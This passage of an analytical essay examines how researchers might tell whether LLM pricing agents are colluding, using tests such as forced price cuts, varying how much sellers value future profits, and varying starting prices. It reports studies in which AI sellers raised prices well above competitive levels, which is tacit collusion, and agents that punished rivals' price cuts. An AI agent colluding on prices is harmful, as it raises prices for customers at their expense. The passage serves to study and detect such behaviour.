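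The transfer to other markets makes it less likely that the guidance simply named a good price, but a fixed rule such as "match your rival and never go lower" would transfer just as well. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the rewriting procedure better qualifies as pursuing profit than the sellers do. Running the same procedure with low prices for customers as its objective would test this. If it then produced the opposite guidance, the objective was shaping the guidance. A separate test would be needed to tell whether sellers following the guidance are pursuing profit or only following the guidance.

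*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of goals, because it varied how much sellers valued future profits. Patient sellers, which valued future profits nearly as much as present ones, raised prices 22% above the competitive level with DeepSeek-R1 and 57% above it with a more recent closed model. Myopic sellers, which cared only about the current period, lowered prices, by 29% with the closed model. These changes are in the direction we would expect if sellers set prices to pursue their goals. In theory, collusion is worthwhile only for patient sellers, who give up the immediate gain from undercutting to protect later profits.

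In the same study, a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered the sellers' prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the product's cost and below the competitive level. A seller maximizing profit without colluding would have stopped at the competitive level. These sellers seem to have treated the instruction as a reason to charge very little, at the expense of their own profits. Ordinary Q-learning programs don't respond to verbal instructions, so this problem is new with LLM sellers.

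### Do rivals punish a price cut?

Economists look for punishment because high prices are hard to sustain without it. Suppose both sellers in the market above charge $5. If one cuts its price to $4, its profit rises from $35 to $36, and it can keep the extra dollar every period if the other never reacts. A seller therefore has a reason to keep charging $5 only if cutting its price would reduce its later profits.

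To test for this, a researcher forces one seller to cut its price from $5 to $4 for a single period, then lets it go back to $5. If the rival stays at $5, the first seller gains $1 from the cut and loses nothing. If the rival charges $4 in the next period, the first seller earns only $30 in that period, which is $5 less than it would have earned otherwise, so the cut wasn't worth making. Prices should then return to $5, since permanent punishment would also eliminate the profits it was meant to protect.

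When Tran and Yu tested agents by forcing price cuts, they allowed for the smaller cut that a seller interested only in today's profit would make anyway. But one trained agent passed the test by copying its rival's last price, which punishes price cuts whether or not the agent intends to discourage them. The test therefore shows that the sellers' behaviour supports high prices, but not whether that is its purpose.

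Changing the consequences of a seller's choices could show whether it is punishing its rival's price cuts or copying its rival's prices. Suppose the program sends one seller a message that its rival's prices are fixed for the rest of the run, mostly at $5 but occasionally at $4. The seller can no longer discourage price cuts or encourage the rival to keep prices high. In the table, $4 earns more than $5 against either price, so a seller that wants profit should charge $4 from then on, while a seller that copies will return to $5 whenever its rival does.

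### Could high prices come from something other than collusion?

Struski and colleagues object to treating prices above the competitive level as a sign of collusion, because this assumes that sellers who aren't colluding would reach that level. In their own auction, LLM agents often didn't reach it. The equilibrium price was $2.00, but the average price in the last round was $2.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1.82 for GPT-5.4. It is simpler to suppose that neither market had settled than to infer, as the usual reading would, that Gemini's sellers and GPT-5.4's buyers were colluding.

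The same objection applies to one-cent price cuts. Sellers might cut this little to avoid a price war, or because they take the latest visible offer as their starting point. Struski and colleagues found that agents anchored in this way on the first offer of a run, and argue that the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

Poor exploration can also keep prices high. If both sellers in the small market start at $5 and neither ever tries $4, their profit index stays at 0.75 for the whole run. They may be pursuing profit without having discovered that a lower price would earn more in the short run. Instructions that warn against risky changes would make this more likely.

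The best reply to these objections is to compare the same model with and without a reason to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, patient sellers' prices ended above the competitive level and myopic sellers' prices ended below it. A general failure to converge wouldn't by itself explain why the two groups deviated in opposite directions. The prompt's wording could still explain the difference, if mentioning the future leads a model to write about price wars and then avoid them. A researcher could check this by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the number of periods left, since a seller has no future profits to protect in the last period.

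Varying the starting price is another way to check whether anchoring or collusion explains the high prices. If it is anchoring, sellers that start at $4 should stay near $4, and those that start at $6 should stay near $6. If it is collusion, sellers that start low should raise their prices. Both could affect the same run, however.

A forced price cut can help distinguish poor exploration from an expectation of retaliation. Suppose the researcher makes one of two sellers at $5 try $4 for a period, and it sees that it earned $36, a dollar more than at $5. If it had stayed at $5 only because it had never tried another price, it now has a reason to keep charging $4. Its rival's profit drops to $30, which gives the rival a reason to try $4 too, and both end up earning $32. But if the seller had expected retaliation all along, it learns nothing new from the extra dollar and should go back to $5.
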